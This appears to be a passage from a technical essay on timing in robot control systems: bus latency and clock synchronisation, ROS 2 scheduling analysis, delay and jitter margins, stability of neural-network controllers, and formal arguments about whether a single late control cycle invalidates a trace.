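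Delays in real robots are longer than the formula predicts, because it leaves out the software on the main device. *AthenaZero* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot with a 1 kHz control loop, reports a measured EtherCAT round trip of about 650 µs. The wire is unlikely to account for most of that. If communication and computation run one after the other, about 350 µs of each cycle remain for the controller.

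EtherCAT devices also share a common time. The main device regularly sends one device's clock reading to the others, which correct for the transmission delay. In the robot from *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026), this keeps the clocks of all devices on the bus within 1 µs of one another, while new target positions go out every millisecond. *Synchronization of PLC Subsystems with the Timing Distribution System* (2026), from the European XFEL X-ray laser, gives the precision as better than 100 ns.

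With a common clock, the motors can all act on their commands at an agreed moment instead of whenever the frames carrying them arrive. A frame that arrives 100 µs early has the same effect as one that arrives 5 µs early. This removes most of the jitter but not the latency, because every command waits for the agreed moment. Any frame that arrives after that moment is late.

A link without a shared clock can distort a motion even when every cycle is on time. *Keeping the Franka Emika Panda alive* (2026) describes the problem for a Franka arm under ROS 2. The workstation uses its own clock to read the next target from a planned trajectory, while the arm treats the targets as exactly 1 ms apart. Suppose a joint should turn at a steady 1 radian per second, and the workstation reads one target 0.05 ms late. That target is too far along, so the commanded speed is 1.05 radians per second in one cycle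 and 0.95 in the next. The joint would have to decelerate at 100 radians per second squared, although the plan contains no deceleration. Reading the trajectory at the time stamped on the arm's own messages eliminated all violations in the tests. But that requires a trajectory given by an explicit formula and a loop that runs exactly at the arm's rate, which cannot be assumed in a general-purpose ROS 2 system.

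### Scheduled time slots

Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) is a set of additions to standard Ethernet that let urgent and ordinary traffic share the same cables. In its scheduled form, all devices and switches share a common clock, and each switch holds or releases each class of traffic according to a repeating timetable. If a command is sent at its planned time, its path is free at every switch, so the timetable determines its latency. A command that misses its slot has to wait for the next one, which may be a whole cycle later.

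The timetable also has to keep ordinary traffic from running into a reserved slot. The largest Ethernet frame takes 122 µs to send at 100 Mbit/s, so a switch must either start its last such frame at least that long before the slot begins or be able to interrupt one partway through.

PROFINET IRT, an older industrial network from Siemens, uses time slots on the same principle. The controller sends a separate frame to each device, starting with the farthest, while the devices send their readings in the opposite direction. For the same seven joints and 1 µs device delay, Robert and colleagues' formula gives a cycle of about 48 µs. EtherCAT is faster here because its seven devices share a frame, while PROFINET must pad each small message to the minimum Ethernet length. The formula assumes perfectly synchronised clocks, and Robert and colleagues expect clock errors to lengthen the cycle.

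| Design | Why the wait for the bus is finite | What can break the bound |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | One less urgent message and a limited number of more urgent ones can go first | A device that sends urgent messages too often |
| EtherCAT | Only the main device starts frames, and their route is fixed | Software that makes the main device send late |
| TSN, scheduled | Urgent traffic has reserved slots | Clocks that drift apart, or a sender that misses its slot |

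Few buses suit a single arm with a fixed set of joints better than EtherCAT. TSN is a better fit when cameras and motors share a network, and CAN is a better fit when there are few messages and the control loop is slower.

Wireless links lack most of these guarantees. *Silicone Ethernet (SEth)* (2026) notes that Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the low-power standard 802.15.4 make devices compete for the channel, back off when it is busy and retry after a loss, much as the original Ethernet did. Other radio systems can also occupy the channel, and scheduling the robot's own devices cannot prevent that. Capping the number of retries limits how long the sender keeps trying, but the message may still never arrive. The 192 ms ceiling for the humanoid's wireless safety link is far too long for a joint controller.

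### EtherCAT on a busy robot computer

On EtherCAT, whether messages arrive on time depends on the main device, which in a modern robot may also be processing camera images. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a six-joint industrial arm with a 1 kHz control loop. In one test, the control program shared the computer's four ARM cores with perception and other software. In the other, a program called Jailhouse partitioned the machine to give the control program its own cores, memory and devices, while the same workload ran elsewhere on the chip.

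Yen and colleagues recorded the frames on the bus for ten minutes per test and compared the length of each cycle with the median:

| Deviation from the median cycle | Shared | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| 99th percentile | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| 99.9th percentile | 101.0 µs | 13.2 µs |
| Largest | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Share above 50 µs | 2.04% | 0% |
| Missed cycles | 0 | 0 |

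Yen and colleagues counted a cycle as missed only if it lasted more than 2 ms, twice its normal length. They would not count a frame that is 0.3 ms late, although it may arrive after the motors act. Isolation may therefore have made a practical difference that the last row does not show.

To prevent that, a designer can have the controller send its frames early by a fixed margin. A margin that covers the largest deviation in the table is about 0.32 ms on the shared computer and 0.03 ms on the isolated one. Isolation therefore frees almost 0.3 ms of every 1 ms cycle for computation, which could make the difference in whether a neural network finishes in time.

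Both margins are based on the largest deviations measured in about 600,000 cycles per test. That is too few cycles to rule out, at 95% confidence, larger deviations occurring as often as 18 times an hour. Partitioning also leaves some parts of a chip shared. In *LITHE* (2026), some jitter remained on a processor core reserved for control, probably because of the shared cache and memory.

The recordings contain the time of each frame but not the age of its data. Frames can leave on time every millisecond and still carry commands based on old sensor readings.

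### Reaction time and data age

Two measures describe the delay through a whole chain of programs and messages. Reaction time is the longest time from an external event to the first output that responds to it. Data age is the longest time a sensor reading can keep influencing the output.

A single program that runs every 1 ms and takes up to 0.3 ms illustrates both reaction time and data age. If someone touches the robot just after the program reads the sensor, the program takes its next reading 1 ms later and produces an output 0.3 ms after that, so the reaction time is 1.3 ms. The data age is also 1.3 ms, because a reading taken at time zero produces an output at 0.3 ms, and the motor follows that output until the next one replaces it at 1.3 ms.

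Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2023), in *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age*, proved that these two maxima are equal under almost any scheduling method, so one calculation gives both. The equality depends on how the two are defined. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency*, count only from the first reading to the last output, which leaves out the wait before the reading. In one of their examples, the reaction time is then 50 time units and the data age is 45.

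Now consider a chain of three stages. A program in the joint prepares the reading in at most 0.3 ms, the controller computes a command in at most 0.5 ms, and the CAN message from the earlier example delivers it in at most 0.54 ms. Each stage has a period of 1 ms, but they run on devices whose clocks are not synchronised. Teper, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling*, use a simple bound for such chains, which they credit to a 2007 paper by Abhijit Davare and colleagues:

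$$L \le \sum_{j} (T_j + R_j)$$

Here $T_j$ is the period of stage $j$ and $R_j$ its worst-case response time. For the three stages,

$$L \le (1 + 0.3) + (1 + 0.5) + (1 + 0.54) = 4.34 \text{ ms}$$

The sum includes the periods because new data can arrive just after each stage has read its input. If the touch happens right after the joint takes a reading, the joint doesn't register it until the next reading, 1 ms later. When the joint's program finishes, the controller may have just started with the old value, so the new value has to wait for the next cycle. The same can happen at the bus.

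Every stage meets its own 1 ms deadline, so checking only those deadlines would reveal no problem. In Muzy's scheme, a proof that bounds the delay from sensor reading to actuation would therefore have to include the waits between stages.

A common clock removes the two waits inside the chain. If the controller starts as soon as the reading is ready, and the message enters the queue as soon as the command is ready, the stages take 1.34 ms in total. A touch that just misses the reading adds 1 ms, which makes the reaction time 2.34 ms.

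Simulating the chain with every program at its slowest can miss the maximum reaction time because of timing anomalies. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* gives an example in which a program outside the chain finishes early and the reaction time rises from 8 to 12 time units. Adding the periods and response times gives a bound of 15 time units for this chain, which is pessimistic but safe in both cases.

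The same paper proposes fixing in advance which run of one program supplies data to which run of the next program. In the experiments, this removed the anomalies and reduced the maximum reaction time by an average of 9 to 12%.

### Logical execution time

Fixing when data move is a stricter way to make a chain predictable. Under logical execution time (LET), a program reads its inputs at the start of a set interval and makes its output available at the end, even if it finishes sooner. In the default form, the interval runs from the program's release to its deadline. If a controller with a 1 ms interval finishes after 0.2 ms, the result stays in a buffer for the remaining 0.8 ms.

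As long as every program finishes within its interval, the outputs appear at the same times on a fast processor as on a slow one. Each program always receives its data from the same run of the program before it, so an early finish cannot cause an anomaly. Wang and colleagues report strong interest in this approach from the car industry, especially for multicore processors.

The drawback is added latency. With 1 ms intervals and a common clock, each of the three stages takes a full millisecond, and a touch that just misses the first reading waits one more, so the worst-case reaction time is 4 ms. Without a common clock, each response time in the sum becomes 1 ms, and the bound rises to 6 ms.

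Shorter intervals recover most of the loss. In flexible LET, an engineer may start an interval later and end it earlier, as long as the program's worst-case response time still fits. In each period, the joint's program could have the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 ms, and the controller could have the interval from 0.5 to 1.0 ms. The message would then use the first 0.54 ms of the next period.

| Arrangement of the three stages | Longest reaction time |
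|---|---|
| No common clock, outputs appear when ready | at most 4.34 ms |
| No common clock, default LET | at most 6 ms |
| Common clock, default LET | 4 ms |
| Common clock, shortened LET intervals | 2.34 ms |

Finding good intervals is difficult for a real system with dozens of programs. Wang and colleagues developed a method to search for them, and in their experiments the optimised intervals gave lower latencies than letting programs pass on their results as soon as they finished. The shorter intervals must be based on sound response-time bounds, because a program that overruns its interval has no valid output to release. A neural network whose maximum execution time has only been measured could overrun at any time.

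### Response times in ROS 2

Many robot builders connect their programs with ROS 2, which adds its own scheduling on top of the operating system's. A component called the executor selects which of a robot's functions runs next. The default executor collects at most one waiting run of each function, runs them all in order of priority, and only then collects again. An urgent function that becomes ready just after the executor has collected must wait for all the collected runs to finish, including the least important.

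According to Al Arafat, Vaidhun and colleagues (2022), the first formal analysis of latency under this arrangement was Casini, Blaß and colleagues' *Response-Time Analysis of ROS 2 Processing Chains Under Reservation-Based Scheduling* (2019). As with CAN, a later paper found fault with the first analysis. *Response Time Analysis and Priority Assignment of Processing Chains on ROS2 Executors* (2020) called the only existing result "both optimistic and pessimistic", meaning that its bounds could be too low as well as too high, and offered new techniques. The analysis for a single thread does not apply to executors that spread the work over several threads, so these needed a separate one, as *Timing Analysis and Priority-driven Enhancements of ROS 2 Multi-threaded Executors* (2024) explains.

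Teper and colleagues changed the executor instead, so that older theory would apply. They started from an alternative that ROS 2 has included since 2023, the events executor, and made it choose the most urgent waiting function after every run. A function still cannot interrupt another, so the situation is the same as on a CAN bus. The worst-case response time of function $k$ is at most the smallest $t$ for which

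$$t \ge C_k + \max_{i \text{ less urgent}} C_i + \sum_{i \text{ more urgent}} \left\lceil \frac{t}{T_i} \right\rceil C_i$$

with $C_i$ now the worst-case execution time of function $i$. Unlike the old CAN formula, this one also counts urgent work that arrives while $k$ itself is running. For message C in the counterexample it gives 5 ms. The true figure is 3.5 ms, so the formula is pessimistic, but it correctly rejects the message.

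To test the new executor, Teper and colleagues ran seven simulated sensor functions on one core of a Raspberry Pi. In the most demanding setting, four camera functions took 16 ms each, two laser-scanner functions took 10 ms each, and the most urgent function, for a motion sensor, took 1 ms and was due every 30 ms. Under the default executor, the motion-sensor function may wait up to 84 ms for the other six, and ROS 2 skips any of its runs that fall due during the wait. Under the new executor, it waits for at most one camera function, and the bound is 18.67 ms, including an allowance for the executor's own work.

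In five-minute runs, the existing executors repeatedly skipped work, in some cases 10% of it. The modified executor skipped nothing, and all its response times stayed within the calculated bounds. In a longer test with part of the Autoware self-driving software, latency along the most important chain was 2.6 times as high with the default executor as with the modified one.

In calculations for thousands of artificial sets of functions, priorities lowered the latency bound for most chains, some by almost 90%, but could raise it for chains with low-priority functions. The bounds also depend partly on measurements, which were used to set the allowance for the executor's work.

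The main gap in the analysis is that it covers only functions that a timer starts at fixed intervals, whereas many ROS 2 functions start when a message arrives. Teper and colleagues only sketch how to include message-triggered functions. An engineer would need a minimum time between messages, which a learned component may not provide if its inference time varies.

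## How much delay the physical system can bear

Bounds on execution time and bus latency together determine the latest moment at which a command can arrive. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly an error grows in the machine and how much room there is to correct it. Until someone works that out, the deadline has no physical justification.

### A worked limit for an unstable system

Some machines, such as a balancing robot, move away from their target unless something corrects them. The simplest model of such a machine is

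$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u$$

where $x$ is the error, $u$ is the command and $a$ is the rate at which an uncorrected error grows. With $a$ = 10 per second the error doubles every 69 ms, which is roughly how fast a 10 cm pendulum tips over from upright. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error, but its information is $\tau$ old, so $u(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau)$. Without delay, the error shrinks for any gain $k$ above $a$.

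At the longest bearable delay, the error neither shrinks nor grows but swings back and forth at a constant size. Inserting $x = \cos\omega t$ into the equation gives two conditions, $k\cos\omega\tau = a$ and $k\sin\omega\tau = \omega$. Solving them for $\tau$ gives the stability limit:

$$\tau < \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-a^2}}$$

| Gain $k$ (per second) | Time to halve an error without delay | Longest constant delay |
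|---|---|---|
| 12 | 347 ms | 88 ms |
| 20 | 69 ms | 60 ms |
| 40 | 23 ms | 34 ms |

As $k$ falls towards $a$, the limit rises towards $1/a$ = 100 ms, so no proportional gain can keep the system stable with a longer delay. A higher gain corrects errors faster but shortens the deadline, because a strong correction based on old information overshoots. Retuning the gains can therefore make a previously safe deadline unsafe, even if the timing stays the same.

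Limited actuators impose another limit, which applies to every controller. If the command cannot exceed $U$, an error larger than $U/a$ keeps growing whatever the controller does. Suppose the machine is at rest when a push leaves it with an error $x_0$. No correction arrives for a time $\tau$, and by then the error has grown to $x_0e^{a\tau}$. Recovery is possible only if

$$\tau < \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{U}{a\,x_0}$$

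A push that takes the machine halfway to the point where it can no longer recover leaves the controller 69 ms to respond, and one that takes it three quarters of the way leaves 29 ms. These limits are the same whether the controller is a neural network or a spring-and-damper law.

### Margins for constant and varying delays

Control engineers call the longest constant delay at which a loop stays stable its delay margin. Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues (2004), in *The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control*, give the formula for a continuous linear loop:

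$$L_m = \frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c}$$

The crossover frequency $\omega_c$ is the frequency at which a signal travels once round the loop and returns with the same amplitude. The phase margin $\varphi_m$ is the extra lag at that frequency that would make the loop unstable. In the worked system, a gain of 20 gives a phase margin of 60° (1.05 radians) and a crossover frequency of 17.3 radians per second. Dividing the first by the second gives the 60 ms delay margin in the table. A gain of 40 raises the phase margin to 76° but lowers the delay margin to 34 ms, because the crossover frequency more than doubles. Both phase margins are well above the usual recommendation of 30° to 45°, so meeting that recommendation is weak evidence that a loop can tolerate a particular delay.

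Delays in a real controller also vary. The jitter margin is the largest variation, on top of a known minimum delay $L$, for which the loop stays stable however the delay changes from cycle to cycle. For a simulated motor-like system with a period of 10 ms and a standard PID controller, Cervin and colleagues calculated that the loop could tolerate a constant delay of up to 7.8 ms, but their theorem guaranteed stability only for variations of up to 3.7 ms. The theorem gives a lower bound, so the true jitter margin may be somewhat larger.

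They then turned the margin into a deadline, $D = L + J_m(L)$, where $J_m(L)$ is the jitter margin. For a second controller, designed for a delay of 5 ms, stability alone would allow a deadline of about 12 ms. Requiring a reserve equivalent to 20° of phase margin cut it to 6.4 ms. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also bases the limit on performance, defining the maximum admissible delay as the longest that keeps a measure of control cost below a threshold. Such a deadline depends on how much loss of quality the designer accepts.

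When sensors report over a shared network, the question is often how long the controller can go without news. *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017), a survey, defines the maximum allowable transfer interval as the longest time between transmissions for which engineers can guarantee stability. If the worked controller holds each command until the next reading and there is no other delay, an interval $T$ multiplies the error by

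$$1 - \left(\frac{k}{a}-1\right)\left(e^{aT}-1\right)$$

The size of this factor stays below 1 for intervals up to 110 ms when $k$ = 20 and up to 51 ms when $k$ = 40. The intervals can vary within that range because each one shrinks the error.

This argument fails for a machine with several state variables, where the factor is a matrix. A product of different matrices can grow even if each one, applied repeatedly, would make the error die away. Schwarzmann and Lunze (2026), in *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter*, simulated a lightly damped system with a nominal period of 100 ms. One controller was stable at steady intervals of 85 ms and 115 ms but diverged when the two alternated, so checking each interval separately would have missed the instability.

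They bound the effect of any interval within a chosen range and design a controller that is provably stable for every sequence of such intervals. They certified one design for variations of up to 22% of the period. A search over repeating patterns found no instability below 41.5%, so the guarantee is conservative by a factor of about two.

These calculations all assume a known linear machine and controller, except for the general idea of a transfer interval, which *Stabilizing Transmission Intervals for Nonlinear Delayed Networked Control Systems* (2016) extends to nonlinear loops. The engineer must still supply bounds on how strongly the loop reacts to outdated data and on how fast the data go out of date between transmissions.

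### Why the formulas do not fit a neural network

A neural network's gain at a given state is the slope of its output there, so the value of $k$ changes from state to state. Suppose a learned controller for the worked system has a slope of 12 near the target and 40 further away. The formula gives a limit of 88 ms near the target and 34 ms further away, but neither limit guarantees stability for a robot that moves between the two regions. As with the alternating intervals, a system that is stable at each fixed value can become unstable when the value changes.

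*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) also says that an engineer may apply linear robustness margins to a justified linear approximation around an operating point, but not to the network itself. Even the range of the network's slopes is hard to know. Sampling many states can miss the steepest slope, while a mathematical bound covers a whole region but usually overestimates. A measured maximum execution time and a safe bound on it differ in the same way.

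Wafi gives a stability test based on the network's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit change in the input. A control loop that passes is stable for every constant delay. A machine that is unstable without control cannot pass, because a falling robot cannot wait indefinitely for a command.

Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, bound the network's output between two straight lines instead. In their example, the output stays between −3 and −2.44 times the measurement over the range they consider. They also prove stability for any constant delay, using a check that takes about 50 µs. An established method failed to certify one of two delay settings. But the proof covers only positive systems, whose variables never fall below zero if they start above it, such as liquid levels in connected tanks. The worked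 system above does not qualify, because delayed feedback can push its error below zero.

*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to a balancing robot. It studies a neural network controller that receives new readings only at irregular times and holds its command in between. The paper derives conditions for stability and estimates the set of starting states from which the loop settles, using a simulated inverted pendulum as the example. The proof requires a linear model with bounded uncertainty, measurements of every state variable and bounds on the network's internal functions near the target. It also covers only gaps between readings that follow the paper's rule for when to transmit, which an overloaded processor does not follow.

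Reachability analysis calculates which states a robot can reach within a given time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between two steps. It bounds the commands the network could give for the current set of states, then calculates where the robot could go while it holds any of those commands for one control interval.

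Suppose the error in the worked system is between 0.9 and 1.1, the network's command is between 12 and 40 times the error, and the interval is 10 ms. The possible commands then range from 10.8 to 44 in the corrective direction. Combining the extremes of error and command gives a next error between 0.53 and 1.10. The true range is 0.62 to 1.08, because the largest error cannot occur together with the smallest command. The extra width accumulates over many steps. The calculation also assumes that each command arrives on time. To cover a delay, an engineer has to add the old command, which is still in force, to the model.

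### Training and testing with delays

Most robot builders train a policy to tolerate delay rather than proving that it can. *QuadKAN* (2025), a study of four-legged robots, describes a typical procedure. The simulator stores past readings from the robot's body. For each training episode, it draws a random delay and gives the policy readings of that age, interpolating between stored values where necessary. Camera images are stored in a separate buffer and have their own random delays. The policy learns commands that work across the range of delays.

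The delay ranges used in training are short. A humanoid in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained with delays of up to 10 ms, and a two-legged robot in *LIPM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Perceptive Locomotion in Bipedal Robots* (2025) with up to 20 ms, which is one period of its 50 Hz policy. *KiRAS* (2026) used 0 to 15 ms for a four-legged robot because one control window contains four simulation steps of 5 ms, so the range reflects the simulator's settings rather than how quickly the robot falls. Training with delays can make a policy more tolerant of them, but it does not show the longest delay the policy can tolerate. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) finds that most methods of this type have no formal stability guarantee.

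Testing gives a rough idea of how much delay a robot can tolerate. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot arm worked smoothly with about 40 ms between sensing and action, although its policy had never trained with random delays. Inference took 5 ms of that. With inference slowed to 60 ms, the arm became jittery and performed much worse.

A tolerable delay measured for a VLA model in such a test applies only to the conditions tested, so it means little unless those conditions are listed. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) delayed a VLA model by 400 ms in simulation. With the camera in its training position, success fell only from 97% to 92%. With the viewpoint shifted by 60°, the same delay cut success from 57% to 6% and raised the share of runs in which the robot knocked something aside or pressed too hard from 21.5% to 58.5%. *Homeward*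 (2026), which also tested altered camera views, found that acting on observations 0.25 seconds old lowered the original policies' success rates by 15 to 48 percentage points. Wen and colleagues add that the best policy at a given latency changes with the task and the speed of the target.

A controller can also try to cancel the delay by prediction. A Smith predictor runs a model of the machine with and without the delay and adds the difference to the sensor reading. If the model is exact, the controller receives the reading it would have had without the delay. Wafi tested this in simulation with a policy trained without delays. On a stable process with a time constant of 156 seconds, the policy alone worked with delays below about 20 seconds, and it did worse on an unstable version of the process. With the predictor, the policy tracked its target in the unstable cases shown, though Wafi's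 stability theorem does not cover them.

Model errors limit how well a predictor can compensate for delay. *Delay compensation of multi-input distinct delay nonlinear systems via neural operators* (2025) uses learned predictors and guarantees stability only while their error stays below a threshold. No predictor can account for an unexpected push in advance, so the actuators still limit how much delay the system can tolerate.

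### Stopping before an obstacle

Braking gives a deadline even for a machine that is perfectly stable. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ covers the distance $v\tau$ while its computers are still reacting, and then needs $v^2/2b$ to stop with deceleration $b$. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, use this to calculate how much time a vehicle has when an obstacle comes into view at distance $s$:

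$$\tau_{\text{detection}} + \tau_{\text{network}} + \tau_{\text{inference}} < \frac{s}{v} - \frac{v}{2b}$$

Detection time here runs from the moment the obstacle becomes visible to the capture of the first image in which the program recognises it. All three delays, and any further delay before the brakes act, reduce the distance left for stopping.

A warehouse robot that drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop, so if an obstacle appears 1.2 m ahead, the robot has 100 ms to start braking. At 2.2 m/s, only 10% faster, the braking distance alone is 1.21 m, and the robot could not stop in time even if it reacted instantly. The same calculation helps determine how far a robot must stay from people.

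Sharma and colleagues simulated a car, a truck and a motorcycle approaching an obstacle. An onboard computer ran a medium-sized detector in 95 ms. A remote server ran a larger, more accurate one in 29 ms, and the median network round trip added 22 ms. The remote setup detected obstacles almost 20 m earlier. Most of that gain must come from better recognition, because a vehicle at 60 mph travels only 1.2 m in the 44 ms saved.

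Slow network responses removed much of the remote arrangement's advantage. With round trips of 55 to 65 ms, it took about as long as the onboard one, and a fast truck braked too late. At the 99th percentile of network latency and beyond, trucks were unsafe even at 40 mph, so the median latency is the wrong figure for the inequality.

### Deadlines inherited from the sampling rate

Sharma and colleagues chose detectors by requiring a response within 100 ms, the interval between camera images, rather than by using their own inequality. They noted that 100 ms is also well below human reaction time. The onboard detector met that deadline, yet the simulated vehicles often stopped in or near the unsafe zone at 40 and 60 mph.

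Cervin and colleagues observed that real-time researchers often treat deadlines as given, and *Designing Bandwidth-Efficient Stabilizing Control Servers* likewise notes that most related work used the deadline as the constraint instead of the controller's stability. For cars that follow one another, *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) relates the permitted communication delay to the distance needed for an emergency stop, but for another controller it sets the deadline equal to the period "for simplification". Deriving the deadline takes more work. Cervin (2003), in *Using Jitterbug to Derive Control Loop Timing Requirements*, calls the link between scheduling and control performance a difficult problem.

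If a deadline is simply the end of the period, missing it may show very little about the robot's safety. But the choice of period depends partly on the loop's bandwidth. Cervin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the period in seconds times the bandwidth in radians per second should be between 0.2 and 0.6. The worked system with $k$ = 20 has a bandwidth of 10 radians per second, so the rule suggests a period of 20 to 60 ms.

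With a period of 20 ms, every command could take effect a full 20 ms after its deadline and the loop would still be stable. With a period of 60 ms, the loop is unstable even if every command takes effect exactly at its deadline. In general, if commands take effect at the end of the period $T$, stability requires

$$\frac{k}{a}\left(e^{aT}-1\right) < 1$$

which means a period below about 40 ms here. An inherited deadline can thus be too strict or too lax, depending on where in the recommended range the period happens to fall.

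In some published examples, a deadline equal to the control period would be too lax. The PID controller in Cervin and colleagues' example has a period of 10 ms but cannot tolerate a constant delay of 8 ms. The arm in *Emergent Dexterity* ran its policy at 10 Hz, a period of 100 ms. It performed badly with 60 ms of inference, although its commands would have taken only about 95 ms, assuming the other delays were unchanged.

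Inherited deadlines have a purpose. If each inference takes longer than the interval between images, unprocessed images accumulate unless the program skips some. Other engineers may also have relied on the deadline. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015), a review, describes a division of labour in which the control designer compensates for a fixed delay and the system designer guarantees that no command exceeds it. It also cites evidence that control loops can tolerate limited variation in delay without obvious loss of performance.

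A late cycle means the robot is operating outside the conditions its designers assumed. To tell whether the delay endangered the robot, we need a limit derived from the machine itself, such as its delay margin or stopping distance. The Franka arm's 1 ms deadline is the length of its communication cycle, and the arm keeps moving through several missed commands in a row, so a single miss is weak evidence of physical danger.

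## Why one late cycle can invalidate a whole trace

In Muzy's scheme, a single late cycle invalidates the robot's whole trace, even though it is weak evidence of physical danger. One could argue for this rule from the definition of a valid trace, from how engineers prove guarantees, or from the machine's motion. These arguments have different premises, so one can hold for a given late cycle while another fails.

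### The argument from definition

The simplest argument has two premises:

1. A trace is valid only if none of its cycles is late.
2. Cycle $k$ was late.

The trace is therefore invalid, and nothing the robot does afterwards can change that.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which require that something never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something does happen, such as "the arm eventually places the part". "No cycle is late" is a safety property in this sense, even if a late cycle could not hurt anyone.

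Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put the distinction into a formula. Let $\sigma$ be an infinite sequence of states, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states and $\beta$ any infinite continuation. $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For "no cycle is late", the shortest bad prefix ends with the first late cycle. A liveness property such as "the arm eventually places the part" has no bad prefixes, since an arm that has not placed the part after an hour may still place it. A requirement to place the part within two seconds does have bad prefixes, so Lamport classes such time limits as safety properties in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025).

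A safety property can be less strict than "no cycle is late". For example, "at most one cycle in any 100 consecutive cycles is late" is a safety property whose shortest bad prefixes contain two late cycles. "In the long run, at most one cycle in a million is late" is a liveness property, because enough punctual cycles can bring any average down. No finite log can violate it, so it cannot be used to judge a single shift. The argument from definition therefore depends entirely on its first premise, which the engineer has to justify.

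Even if the premise is justified, the argument shows only that the trace as a whole is invalid. The first $k-1$ cycles contain no late cycle, so they form a shorter valid trace.

### The argument from proof

Engineers often want to prove that a controller keeps the robot within a set $S$ of acceptable states, for example those in which every joint stays close to its target. A common method is induction over control cycles. With $x_k$ for the state at the start of cycle $k$, the premises are:

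1. The robot starts in an acceptable state: $x_0 \in S$.
2. If $x_k \in S$ and the command of cycle $k$ takes effect on time, then $x_{k+1} \in S$.

If every cycle is on time, the robot never leaves $S$. Lamport used the same method in 1977 to prove that one program never puts a message into a full buffer and another never takes one from an empty buffer. He showed that the programs start in a "legitimate" state and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state.

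Now suppose cycle $k$ is late. The second premise does not cover that cycle, so the proof no longer shows that $x_{k+1}$ is in $S$, though it may be. The same is true of every later state, because each step of the proof relies on the one before.

Some robot specifications state such conditions explicitly. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) use specifications of the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system meets these requirements" to generate programs that supervise robots. The program must meet its safety requirements for as long as the initial and safety assumptions have held. Under this rule, a controller that assumes commands arrive on time keeps its safety guarantee up to the late cycle.

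A real failure can follow when a proof stops applying. Lamport's book describes Michael Fischer's algorithm, which uses timing to keep two programs from using the same resource at once. Suppose it controls access to a bin that two robot arms share. When an arm's program finds the bin free, it must write its name in a shared variable within 1 ms. It then waits at least 2 ms and lets the arm enter only if its name is still there. By then, any other program that found the bin free has also written its name, so only the last writer's arm enters.

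Suppose both programs find the bin free at time zero. Program A writes its name at 0.5 ms, checks at 2.5 ms and sends its arm in. Program B should write its name by 1 ms but is late and writes it at 3 ms, then checks at 5 ms. If program A's arm is still in the bin, program B finds its own name and sends its arm in, and the two can collide. If program A's arm left at 4 ms, program A has cleared the variable, so program B goes back to waiting. The proof no longer applies in either case, although only the first risks a collision.

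### The argument from physics

The physical argument is about what happens to the machine:

1. The actuators have limited strength, so there are states from which the robot cannot recover.
2. While a command is missing, the robot's state keeps changing.
3. During cycle $k$, the state changed so much that recovery became impossible.

No later command can then save the run. Unlike the other two arguments, this one would show that the late cycle did harm, but its third premise is often false.

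The unstable machine from the discussion of delay illustrates this. Its error grows at a rate of 10 per second, and the actuators cannot correct an error above a certain limit. The table gives the smallest errors, as a share of that limit, at which one missing command makes recovery impossible.

| Time without a new command | Growth of an uncorrected error | Recovery lost if the motor applies nothing | Recovery lost if the motor holds a full-strength command in the wrong direction |
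|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1% | Above 99% | Above 98% |
| 20 ms | 22% | Above 82% | Above 64% |
| 100 ms | 172% | Above 37% | Even from zero error |

One missing command at 1 kHz matters only if the machine is already on the verge of falling, but at 10 Hz it can topple a machine that was standing perfectly upright. *Real-Time scheduling* likewise states that the effect of a missed deadline depends on the control law, the motion of the physical system and the sampling period. According to *REPOSE* (2026), a study of security in control systems, tasks can often miss a deadline without significantly affecting safety.

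How long a robot can wait also changes from moment to moment. *Robust Control Invariance and Communication Scheduling in Lossy Wireless Networked Control Systems* (2020) therefore computes measurement deadlines that change as the systems run. In one simulation, the shortest deadline for one of the systems was 2 time steps under one communication schedule and 6 under another.

### Four test cases

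The arguments can be tested on three late cycles that appear harmless and one trace that has no late cycle but is still faulty.

| Case | Argument from definition | Argument from proof | Argument from physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is at rest with its brakes on | Succeeds | Succeeds until someone extends the proof | Fails |
| The late command equals the one the motors are holding | Succeeds | Depends on how the proof describes a step | Fails |
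| The robot is measured back inside $S$ | Succeeds | Succeeds only for the gap | Fails |
| Every cycle is on time but small errors add up | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

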